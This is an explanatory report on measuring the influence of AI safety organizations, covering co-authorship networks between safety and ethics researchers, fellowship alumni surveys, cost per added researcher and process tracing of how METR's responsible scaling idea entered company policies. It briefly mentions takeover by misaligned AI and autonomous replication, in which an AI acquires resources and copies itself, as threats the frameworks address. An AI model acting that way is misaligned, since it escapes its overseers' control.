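Co-authorship has received more attention. Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics, starting from 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They needed the second filter because, in a test, the keywords alone accepted 41% of unrelated papers as safety research and 56% as ethics research. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that is the plain agreement rate (111/120). Kappa would be lower because it corrects for chance agreement.

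Each paper's score is the proportion of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and each author's score is based on the scores of their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp, which gives an external–internal index of −0.66. If the camps were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, about 50% of collaborations would be within the same camp.

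To test whether chance could explain the result, they compared the network with two sets of 1,000 randomized versions. The first set kept the collaborations but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The second kept each author's number of co-authors but chose those co-authors at random. Same-camp collaboration was significantly more common in the real network than in either set.

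However, some of the separation comes from how Roytburg and Miller labelled people. Two researchers who have only ever written together get identical scores, whatever they study, and shuffling the labels removes that match. The real network would therefore look more divided than the shuffled ones even if researchers ignored camp when choosing co-authors. The camps also overlap more than a reader would guess from the headline figure. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had keywords from both lists in their papers. Someone whose papers are all pure safety cannot have written with someone whose papers are all pure ethics, because their joint paper would have to be both. Every collaboration across the divide must therefore include at least one of these mixed authors, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably counted with the side they leaned towards.

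Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the camps, though their detailed results are for authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link someone in safety to someone in ethics. The figure was still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, and 77.0% when the collaborations were rewired. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, whichever camp they belong to.

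Chains of up to five collaborations connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% in randomly labelled networks. The same chains connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. With chains of up to seven, the gap between safety–ethics pairs and the average for pairs within a camp is no longer statistically significant.

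The study compares safety with ethics, so it doesn't measure whether a dedicated organization reached outsiders. If a METR researcher wrote a paper with a safety researcher at a university with no earlier connection to METR, the study would count it as collaboration within the safety camp. To study METR, someone would have to relabel every author as inside or outside its founding community and rerun the analysis.

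### Is co-authorship better evidence than citation?

Roytburg and Miller prefer co-authorship to citations because people who write a paper together engage fully with each other's research, whereas citations are a noisy sign of how readers received a work. They add that AI research is highly collaborative, which provides many co-authorships to analyse, and that citations make the separation between communities harder to study because they go only one way.

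These are good reasons to study collaboration, but they matter less for measuring how far one organization's problem has spread. If a team in Seoul read a Timaeus paper and built on it without contacting Timaeus, that would be an excellent sign of growth, but it would appear only in the citations, not in the co-authorship network. Co-authors may have joined a project because the organization recruited or paid them, and some don't engage fully with the work, supplying only data or computing time. Citations also show who took up whose idea, which an evaluator needs to know.

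Citations are noisy, but sorting them into uptake and passing mentions removes some of the noise. Roytburg and Miller say that their results show social and institutional separation, not necessarily a lack of shared ideas. An evaluation can use co-authorship to identify who belongs to the founding community and citations to measure how far its ideas spread.

### The dispute over insularity

Critics of AI safety argue that too few of its ideas spread beyond the field. The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often work, live and socialize with one another and depend on the same donors. It warns that groupthink could pass for truth and a few ideas could dominate. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability partly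 to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to the subject ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a more systematic case in a 2024 study of the field's epistemic culture (its shared values and ways of producing knowledge). They examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work, they argue that people interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into a single community, in which recruiting members and producing research reinforce each other. Its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organizations. If that is right, an evaluator who relies on affiliations will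 mistake many insiders for outsiders. But Ahmed and colleagues looked mainly at places where the community gathers, and they say little about the researchers with no visible link to safety organizations, who write most of the safety papers at the main conferences.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that isolation affects how researchers write. Shao and Sourati (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, used co-authorship to estimate how isolated each subfield was from others. In most of the scientific and technical disciplines they studied, researchers in more isolated subfields stated their conclusions with greater certainty. This is only a correlation, and confident wording does not mean the conclusions were wrong.

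Defenders reply that close contact saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to message someone you know than to vet a stranger. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, pointed out that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, said people have usually seen the big machine learning papers on Twitter before a conference presents them. Mainstream publication doesn't guarantee independence either. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the editors of the journal issue that included work on the culture of AI safety argued that a small group of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can say in mainstream venues.

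The charge of groupthink may also be exaggerated. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts in the field, found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. But many of the experts still held those views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. A community can also argue a lot internally while paying little attention to anyone else.

Speed and openness conflict less once a result is published. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes requiring researchers to publish the materials behind their work, so that outsiders can challenge claims from a close-knit community. A team with no ties to Apollo could then rerun Apollo's experiments, and a published replication would be much stronger evidence of outside uptake than another passing citation.

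## Where alumni work and what they say influenced them

An organization can change someone's career even if that person never cites its papers, and career records capture some of these cases. Many people list their jobs on LinkedIn or a personal website, so an evaluator can look up an organization's alumni, including those who would ignore a survey. Most of the records so far concern fellowships, which train people for a few months and then send them elsewhere. Organizations such as METR and Timaeus are young and have few former staff to follow, but the same methods would apply to them.

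The largest collection covers 647 current and former participants in nine AI safety fellowships, including MATS, ERA in Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) fellowship. Its compiler chose programmes that could lead directly to a job, went through the participants' profiles by hand and noted which other fellowships each person had done. To classify current jobs, the compiler extracted data with AI tools and then judged, without a formal definition, whether each person worked in AI safety. The compiler acknowledges that the resulting figures are rough.

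Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship under study and 72 had done one after it, so 13 did both. Several programmes can therefore count the same person as a success, and a funder who adds up their placements will count that person more than once. The compiler found at least 43 moves between two of the nine fellowships, 13 of them between GovAI and ERA. For example, one alumna featured in ERA's *Alumni outcomes* later became a research scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

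The next position was another fellowship for 20% of ERA's alumni and 7% of MATS's. A second fellowship should not count as a job in the field, though it isn't necessarily wasteful, since some people need six months rather than three to change careers.

### Labs, universities and partners

The compiler estimated that 4.5% of the 647, about 30 people, worked at frontier labs (the companies building the most advanced AI) outside their safety teams. These jobs add nobody to AI safety, and the field loses anyone who would otherwise have done safety work. The line between safety and other work is not always clear. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, one person who ticked "working/interning on AI capabilities" described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

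A job on a lab's safety team counts as safety work, but the lab could probably have hired someone else capable, because many trained people compete for few such jobs. MATS followed up with 18 researchers about five months after they finished an extended stay in 2024. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person did join a lab, in a technical role unrelated to safety.

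Four of the 18 were doing PhDs. University positions are different because a department that admits a student to work on AI safety might otherwise have admitted someone to study computer vision, in which case safety gains a researcher without the department growing. Alumni at universities can also reach people with no ties to the founding community. One respondent to the 2024 survey had interested others at their university in alignment, and their adviser was about to offer a course on safety. But an evaluator has to check what each person works on, because another respondent was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time.

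Some alumni go to work for the organization or its partners, such as its mentors and funders. One researcher did MATS with mentors at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and has worked there since. Another took part in MATS's pilot, sent the organizers a document on how to improve the programme and now co-leads it. Both may have been excellent hires, but their jobs and funding came from the founding community, so these hires are weak evidence of growth outside it.

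Six of the 18 were doing independent research. They had not filled a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else, though some may have received a grant that would otherwise have funded another safety project.

### When a placement adds a researcher

A placement makes the field larger only if it meets two conditions:

1. The person would not otherwise have entered the field.
2. The role would not otherwise have been filled as well.

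If the person would have entered anyway, the programme is taking credit for a career it did not cause. If an equally good candidate would have filled the role, the result is displacement. The number of researchers added is therefore:

added researchers = placements × share who would not otherwise have entered × share of their roles that would not otherwise have been filled as well

Suppose a programme places 50 people. Thirty percent of them would not otherwise have entered the field, and half of the roles those people took would have gone unfilled or gone to someone clearly worse:

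50 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5 added researchers

The programme can truthfully report 50 placements, but the field has grown by seven or eight people. That growth figure depends heavily on two shares that nobody knows well. If they are 0.1 and 0.2, the programme adds one researcher, and if they are 0.6 and 0.8, it adds 24.

The formula leaves out acceleration. Someone who would have entered a year later anyway fails the first condition, but the field still gains a year of their work. MATS says its main aim is to speed up entry into AI safety and that it picks the strongest applicants. An evaluation of MATS should therefore estimate how much sooner people entered the field, as well as how many people the program added.

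The second condition depends on whether the field is short of people or of jobs. Suppose an alumnus takes a job at Apollo, and the runner-up takes a university job that would otherwise have stayed vacant. The field has gained a researcher, even though Apollo has the same number it would have had anyway. If there are no other vacancies, the runner-up, or someone the runner-up displaces, ends up outside the field.

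Jobs for junior researchers seem scarce. Three of the 18 people in MATS's follow-up were unemployed, which MATS attributes partly to there being fewer safety positions than researchers who want them. A 2026 review of hiring in AI safety found a shortage of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, whom a three-month fellowship can't quickly produce. So probably only a small share of junior roles would otherwise have been filled less well, while a programme that finds a good head of operations may easily meet the second condition.

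Employers know more than alumni do about who else could have filled a job. Evaluators can ask hiring managers who else was in the final round and what the organization would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Records of how long vacancies stay open, and how often employers advertise them again, would also help. But there is little such evidence. 80,000 Hours has reported 15 placements through its headhunting service in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate, though the employer might still have found someone just as good. In 2026 MATS interviewed funders, think tanks, AI companies and government bodies about the staff they need, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

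Training programmes can also help employers without adding anyone to the field. If a place on a competitive fellowship is a reliable sign of ability, employers spend less time screening applicants. An evaluation should include that benefit too, but report it separately from field growth.

### What MATS alumni reported

Public records cannot show whether someone would have entered the field anyway, so most programmes ask their alumni. One of the more detailed surveys, run by MATS in 2024, covers only people who took part between late 2021 and summer 2023, when MATS was much smaller. Seventy-two alumni answered, a response rate of 46%. About half of them were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing independent alignment research.

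The result MATS still cites most as evidence of its effect concerns publications: 78% thought that, if they had never joined the programme, theirs would "possibly" or "probably" not exist. Only 68% had published any alignment research, so the 78% presumably refers to them, or about 38 people. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post.

MATS reported "possibly" and "probably" as one figure, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 38 gave each answer. If "possibly" meant a one-in-four chance and "probably" meant three in four, the expected number of publications that depended on MATS would be 19 if half chose each answer, but only nine or ten if all 38 chose "possibly". The answers about timing are easier to use. Ten percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

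MATS also asked how it had helped alumni get through job interviews. Forty-nine percent said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could easily recognize. This distinction matters for the second condition because better skills let someone do work they could not have done before, while a better credential may only help them beat an equally able rival.

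MATS said in 2026 that it was working on an updated impact analysis. In the meantime it has analysed a survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents, as part of a review of how it selects applicants. When MATS counted the ways respondents thought it had helped them, better skills came up 32 times, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. Résumés and references together came up more often than skills. In the employer figures for one cohort, 94% of respondents were recorded under safety organizations and 100% under frontier labs, so the categories must overlap, and the totals do not show how many people work at each.

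### Surveys of people already in the field

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) asked people who were already doing work it considered important, or seemed likely to do such work, how they had got there. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes the first survey, which covered people doing or interested in "longtermist priority work", meaning work to improve the long-term future. The survey was long and asked about respondents' life stories and about specific organizations. Open Phil asked in several ways what had been important in people's journeys, and derived a separate measure from each.

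The 2023 survey was similar and had 329 respondents, including employees of AI labs, staff of policy and technical organizations, and promising people early in their careers. Respondents were asked to name, without a list to choose from, the four most important influences on their current career path. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organization that the funder's capacity-building team was supporting.

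| Influence named in the top four | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Asking without a list was a good choice, because people shown the name of a programme they once attended may give it more credit than they would have unprompted. Many respondents had been influenced years before they applied to a fellowship, often by friends or a student group, so some of what looks like a fellowship's effect in its records began earlier. MATS's low figure is weak evidence about its influence, because the programme was still small and had been running for less than two years.

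However, the survey cannot show how often any of these influences works. It covered people who had joined the field or seemed likely to, and left out those who attended a university group and then went into other work. The 82 people who named university groups might have come from 200 members or from 20,000. The 2020 survey by Rose was also biased towards finding influence, because it focused on people who were likely to have been influenced fairly recently, if at all. That made sense for learning which programmes were currently working, but it makes the results a poor guide to the field as a whole.

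Alumni may name an influence as important even if they would have entered the field without it. Suppose a student reads about AI risk on the 80,000 Hours website, joins a university group and attends a conference, and any one of these would have been enough to bring them into the field. The student could honestly list all three as influences, although removing any one would have changed nothing and removing all three might have kept them out. A survey of influences can therefore support the claim that the programmes together made a difference without showing that any one of them did.

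The results have practical consequences because the team that ran the surveys gave away more than $150 million in 2025. One of its staff has cited the results as evidence that programmes reliably change careers. According to MATS, Coefficient Giving has also done several detailed studies of MATS's impact but has not published them.

### Four conversion rates for one programme

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in AI safety into small teams, each working on a research project with a mentor. In 2023 it commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to estimate what share of participants had become safety researchers because of the camp. Arb disclosed that two of its directors were alumni of the camp, and a colleague did the work independently. Arb's estimates range from 1.6% to 20.8%, depending on the evidence and assumptions used.

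Arb began with publication records for 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth or sixth camp, all of which were online and long enough ago for participants to have published something since. Of these, 21 (20.8%) had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one piece afterwards, excluding the camp project and any work that followed from it. This method counts every new author as someone the camp brought into the field, including anyone who was already about to start a PhD in machine learning.

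To remove such cases, Arb excluded anyone among the 21 who had earlier research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed direction. But the stricter rule would also exclude an experienced machine learning researcher who moved into safety because of the camp, who would be a real gain for the field and probably a larger one than a beginner. Both rules miss people who went into policy or engineering and never published.

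Arb also surveyed the camp's alumni. Four of the 24 respondents, or 16.7%, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People whose lives the camp had changed were presumably more likely to reply, so Arb calculated a lower bound of 4 out of 249, or 1.6%, by assuming the camp had not been pivotal for anyone who didn't respond.

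| Evidence | Who counts as converted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Publication records | Everyone whose first AI publication came after the camp | 21/101 = 20.8% |
| Publication records | The same, without people who had relevant research experience | 8/101 = 7.9% |
| Survey respondents | Those who called the camp pivotal | 4/24 = 16.7% |
| All 249 alumni | The same four, assuming no converts among the rest | 4/249 = 1.6% |

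The survey drew so few answers that each one noticeably changes the rate. Elsewhere in the assessment, Arb refers to five respondents who called the camp pivotal, and counting five instead of four would raise the survey rate from 16.7% to 20.8%. One of these respondents was a co-founder of Arb. The assumption about people who did not reply matters even more, since it accounts for the whole tenfold gap between 16.7% and 1.6%.

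Arb considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure and estimated, with 70% confidence, that a future camp would convert between 5% and 10% of its participants. The analyst had expected almost everyone to have been heading for AI safety already and was surprised to find clear exceptions. One of the eight went on to work at Redwood Research and another at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. But participants who changed direction after the camp may have done so for other reasons. Arb acknowledged that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, some of whom would have entered the field another way.

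### What an added researcher costs

Arb turned these rates into costs by dividing the price of a camp by the number of researchers it produced. It assumed 100 participants and a budget of either $60,000 or $300,000:

- $60,000 / (10% × 100) = $6,000 per new researcher
- $60,000 / (5% × 100) = $12,000
- $300,000 / (10% × 100) = $30,000
- $300,000 / (5% × 100) = $60,000

Arb's summary gives the middle two figures, $12,000 to $30,000. Most of the spread between $6,000 and $60,000 comes from the budget, because the conversion rate varies only by a factor of two. Using the highest and lowest of the four measured rates instead would widen the range to between about $2,900 and $187,000.

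These costs also assume that the second condition always holds. If half of the new researchers took roles that someone equally good would have filled, each added researcher would cost twice as much. Arb considered a version of this problem, pointing out that new researchers do little for the field if funding limits it, since they would compete with existing researchers for the same grants. A new researcher paid by a government or a company is more valuable to a safety funder, who benefits from the researcher's later work without paying for it.

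For comparison, Arb looked at grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many independent safety researchers. A year of training cost the fund about $53,000 per person, even generously assuming that every grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have succeeded. The camp looks cheaper, but it works with people at an earlier stage, many of whom need more training afterwards. Someone who attended the camp and then received a year's training grant would have cost about $65,000 to $83,000 in total. One alumnus took an online course alongside the camp, then did two rounds of MATS, and then did independent research on a grant. If each programme divides its own budget by the number of researchers it helped, each will report a cost well below the full cost of that career.

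A cheap programme can look very effective when nobody adjusts for what participants would have done anyway. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, spent about £440 per student on its 2022 alignment course. It estimated from application forms that 18 of the 342 participants, or 5%, were working on AI safety when it accepted them. Using public career records and a survey, it later estimated that 37% were. That is an increase of about 109 people, at roughly £1,400 each if the course caused all of the changes, or about £14,000 each if it caused one in ten. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, later wrote that people take such a course because they are already interested, "so you'll never know the counterfactual".

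ML4Good, which has run AI safety bootcamps since 2022, has tried to make its estimates easier to check. In 2026 it published an impact assessment that it had previously used in a funding application. In the assessment, ML4Good disclosed the response rate of its alumni survey, tried to extrapolate to people who had not replied, and included all its costs when calculating the cost per outcome. A bootcamp costs about €30,000 for around 20 participants, or about €1,500 each. A former staff member told the interviewer Gaspar that ML4Good's founder had also tried hackathons, talks and online courses, but found that bootcamps drew the most people into full-time safety work for the money spent.

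ML4Good also chose its measures of success before surveying alumni, though not before running the bootcamps. Choosing in advance makes it harder to highlight whichever result turns out best. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good intends to add one for its next cohort. Still, few programmes have published as much. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026 found that only two had given a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one had given a full cost per outcome.

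### What participants know about their own choices

People who answer a survey tend to differ from those who don't. The 2024 MATS survey got responses from 72 of about 157 alumni, and 56 of the 72 (78%) were working on alignment. The share among all alumni could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. In a 2026 call for applicants, MATS said 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working in AI safety or security. If that figure comes from career records for all of those alumni, nonrespondents were about as likely to work in the field as respondents.

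Evaluators in other fields check for non-response bias by comparing surveys with records. Klerman and Herr (2022), in *Survey Non-Response Bias in the Evaluation of the Ready to Work Partnership*, examined it in a US Labor Department training programme, where government data on jobs and earnings covered nearly everyone in the study. AI safety programmes could make a similar comparison using LinkedIn profiles and publication lists. This would show whether respondents had more successful careers than other alumni, but not whether they were more inclined to credit the programme.

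Gratitude is harder to correct for. The organization asking the question has often given respondents money, friends and a mentor, and respondents may still want its help. In the 2024 survey, 39% of alumni said they would benefit from job recommendations and 46% from more connections to collaborators. Even an honest respondent who is unsure whether to tick "possibly" or "probably" may choose the answer that gives the organization more credit.

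Hindsight can distort answers in either direction. Someone who now works in AI safety may remember a fellowship as the turning point in a gradual change, while someone else may feel that success was always likely and forget how close they came to giving up. One fellowship programme reduces this problem by rating each participant's expected contribution before the fellowship starts. In the programme's own example, a fellow's rating rises from 2 to 10, and she and the staff agree that 10% of the change was due to the programme, which would give it credit for 0.8 points. The first rating can't be changed in hindsight, but the 10% is still a guess by the fellow and staff, who both have a stake in the result.

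Defenders of surveys can reply that participants know things about their choices that no record shows. A LinkedIn profile doesn't show whether someone had another job offer, had been rejected everywhere else or was about to abandon research. One AI Safety Camp alumnus said the main benefit was encouragement to think of themselves as capable of the work, and guessed that perhaps a quarter of their cohort had needed that encouragement.

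Participants also report harm in cases that would be recorded as successes. One respondent told MATS, "If not for MATS I likely wouldn't have gone into technical research", and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Another said that the experience had been slightly negative overall and had slowed their involvement in AI safety. Gratitude doesn't easily explain answers like these, so they deserve more weight than general praise.

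Alumni can report the facts of their situation more reliably than they can say what would have happened without the programme. A programme will therefore learn more by asking which other offers they held, and when those offers expired, than by asking whether it changed their lives. It can also ask applicants, before they know the result, what they will do if they are rejected, and later check how accurate the rejected applicants' predictions were.

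## Tracing an organization's concepts in developers' policies

An organization can also influence what AI companies do, and neither citation counts nor career records are good at showing it. But many companies publish their safety policies with dates and version numbers, so an evaluator can follow an idea from the organization that proposed it into the documents of the developers that took it up:

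1. Find the earliest public statement of the concept, and any evidence that people discussed it privately before then.
2. Find its first appearance in each developer's policy, using the original version rather than the current one.
3. Look for a link between the two, such as an acknowledgement, unusual wording that they share, a named consultation or staff who moved from the organization to the developer.
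4. List other explanations for the developer's policy and look for evidence that would favour one over another.

The rarer a shared term is, the more strongly it suggests a common source. Two companies that use the same odd acronym probably have one, but they could both promise "risk assessment" without ever having heard of each other.

### Four tests of a causal claim

The fourth step is a form of process tracing, in which researchers use clues within a single case to decide between rival explanations. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, set out a widely used version for political science. Evaluators also apply the method to advocacy, and *CDI Practice Paper Annex 10* (2015) illustrates the steps with a campaign for universal health care. There are four kinds of test, which differ in what a pass or a fail does to the claim:

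- A straw-in-the-wind test looks for evidence that is somewhat more likely if the claim is true. Passing helps the claim a little and failing hurts it a little.
- A hoop test looks for something that must be there if the claim is true. Failing rules the claim out, or nearly does, but passing only keeps it in the running.
- A smoking-gun test looks for something that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false. Passing strongly supports the claim. Failing weakens it only slightly, because many real causes leave no such evidence behind.
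- A doubly decisive test is both a hoop and a smoking gun, so passing confirms the claim and excludes its rivals, and failing eliminates it. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, notes that evaluators rarely have evidence this good.

Bayes' rule makes the differences precise. For a piece of evidence E:

odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E if the claim is true) / P(E if the claim is false)

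The table applies the rule to a claim that starts at 50%. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Test | P(E) if true | P(E) if false | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 0.40 | 0.02 | 95% | 38% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 98% | 5% |

Evidence rarely fits neatly into one type. An acknowledgement in a company's policy is weaker as a smoking gun if the company thanks everyone who commented on a draft.

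### Responsible scaling policies, 2023 to 2026

METR has one of the best-documented claims to have put an idea into company policy. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks and states that METR introduced the concept behind them in 2023.

METR was then called ARC Evals and was still part of the Alignment Research Center. Its original statement of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), defined an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improve. A good policy would have five components: limits on capability, protections, evaluations to detect when a model is nearing a limit, a planned response that could include a pause, and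 accountability.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes its general description of such policies |
| December 2023 | ARC Evals becomes METR, and OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and days later 16 companies promise frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit |
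| October 2024 | Anthropic's version 2.0 |
| 2025 | The number of companies with frameworks more than doubles, to at least 12 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.0 drops the commitment to pause |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.4 |

The 2025 count comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). METR lists the twelve companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

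Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the system implicitly required a temporary pause in training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

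Version 3.0 removed that language. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by foreign states from its commitments to its recommendations. In return, it promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a published list of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this division and adds that the company "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". METR's index *Published company policies* still listed version 3.4 as current in November 2026.

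### How strong METR's claim is

For ARC Evals' idea to pass a hoop test as a cause of Anthropic's policy, it must have reached Anthropic before the policy was written. Using the date ARC Evals published the idea instead would make it fail the test and suggest that ARC Evals copied Anthropic, because Anthropic's policy came out a week earlier. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the writing of version 3.0 of the policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the basic idea and pitch it. ARC Evals had also mentioned consulting several parties, and it cited in a footnote public discussions of responsible scaling by a California state senator, the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan and Anthropic.

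Anthropic's original announcement is close to conclusive evidence that ARC Evals influenced its policy. The company recognized ARC Evals' leadership in "originating and spearheading" a broader framework "which inspired our approach", and also thanked it for help with evaluating autonomous capabilities. A company has little reason to credit another organization for its own idea. Anthropic might have been generous to an ally, but Karnofsky's account supports the same sequence of events.

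This shows that ARC Evals influenced Anthropic, but not what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Karnofsky notes that there was already a lot of interest in testing models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and other companies had also made safety commitments to the White House, and Anthropic observed that these overlapped considerably with its requirements for the models it had at the time. Anthropic therefore seems likely to have adopted some kind of testing policy even without ARC Evals. ARC Evals has the best claim to credit for the idea of tying test results to conditions for stopping, which is harder to find in those earlier commitments.

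Anthropic is also a poor test of whether the idea spread beyond METR's founding community. ARC Evals credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and Karnofsky with help on framing. Karnofsky started advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it and joined full-time in January 2025, so one of the idea's original promoters had considerable influence on the later versions. Adoption by a cloud provider in Abu Dhabi or a search company in South Korea would be better evidence of spread.

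Two of those later companies have specific links to METR. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, writes that it built its framework in collaboration with METR and SaferAI, a French nonprofit. This is strong evidence that METR affected the framework's content, though G42 may have decided to write one for other reasons. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, listed "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (ARA)" among its four main threats. ARC Evals had used the same phrase and abbreviation in 2023 for an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. Magic could have picked up the term from another company's documents, but the term still traces back to METR.

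METR's method of setting thresholds spread much further than its focus on autonomous replication, the danger it had studied most closely. In METR's list of the threats that each framework covers, only Magic's framework names autonomous replication. Naver and xAI list loss of control and Microsoft lists advanced autonomy, which may include something similar, but most companies concentrate on biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

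In September 2023, ARC Evals also described an outcome it hoped for and thought realistic. More than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, outsiders would then compare and criticize the policies, and regulators would eventually build on the results. Something like each of these has happened. A forecast made in advance is better evidence of ARC Evals' influence on the policies than an account given afterwards, but it is still weak evidence, because an organization that only foresaw where companies were heading would have made the same forecast.

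No doubly decisive evidence has emerged. Such evidence might be internal records showing that Anthropic had decided against any such policy, changed its mind because of ARC Evals' pitch, and received no similar proposal from anyone else.

### Other reasons for companies to publish

The Seoul summit is the most serious rival explanation for the later frameworks. Sixteen companies signed its Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined afterwards. They agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled to 12 in 2025, at least seven of the 12 were new that year. The Paris deadline explains this timing much better than a web page from 2023 does.

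Signing the Seoul commitments was not enough to make a company publish a policy. All 12 companies in METR's directory, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had signed, but six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing when METR updated it. The remaining two signatories had published something different. IBM summarized its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Anthropic and OpenAI published their policies months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot explain those either. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the summit, perhaps in anticipation of it.

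An evaluator should not simply subtract the companies whose policies Seoul explains from METR's total. The signatories promised to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, which closely resembles ARC Evals' proposal. If the officials who drafted the commitments took this structure from METR or from Anthropic's policy, the summit helped spread METR's idea. Donelan's early interest makes this plausible, since Britain co-hosted the summit, but proving it would require drafts of the commitments or testimony from their negotiators.

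The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025, too late to have prompted most of the original frameworks unless developers anticipated it, but it seems to have shaped revisions. In the version of its framework that followed the Code, Google DeepMind promises an update at least once a year, and sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence "has been materially undermined". The Code's rule on reassessment uses both phrases and also pairs adequacy with adherence. This much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it is strong evidence that the Code influenced at least one clause.

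METR borrows from the Code too. It based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code and secondarily on its own comparison of company policies. It also offers smaller developers a template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. If a company's next policy resembles METR's example, the wording may therefore have come from the Code. An evaluator who searches for shared phrases has to check which document used them first.

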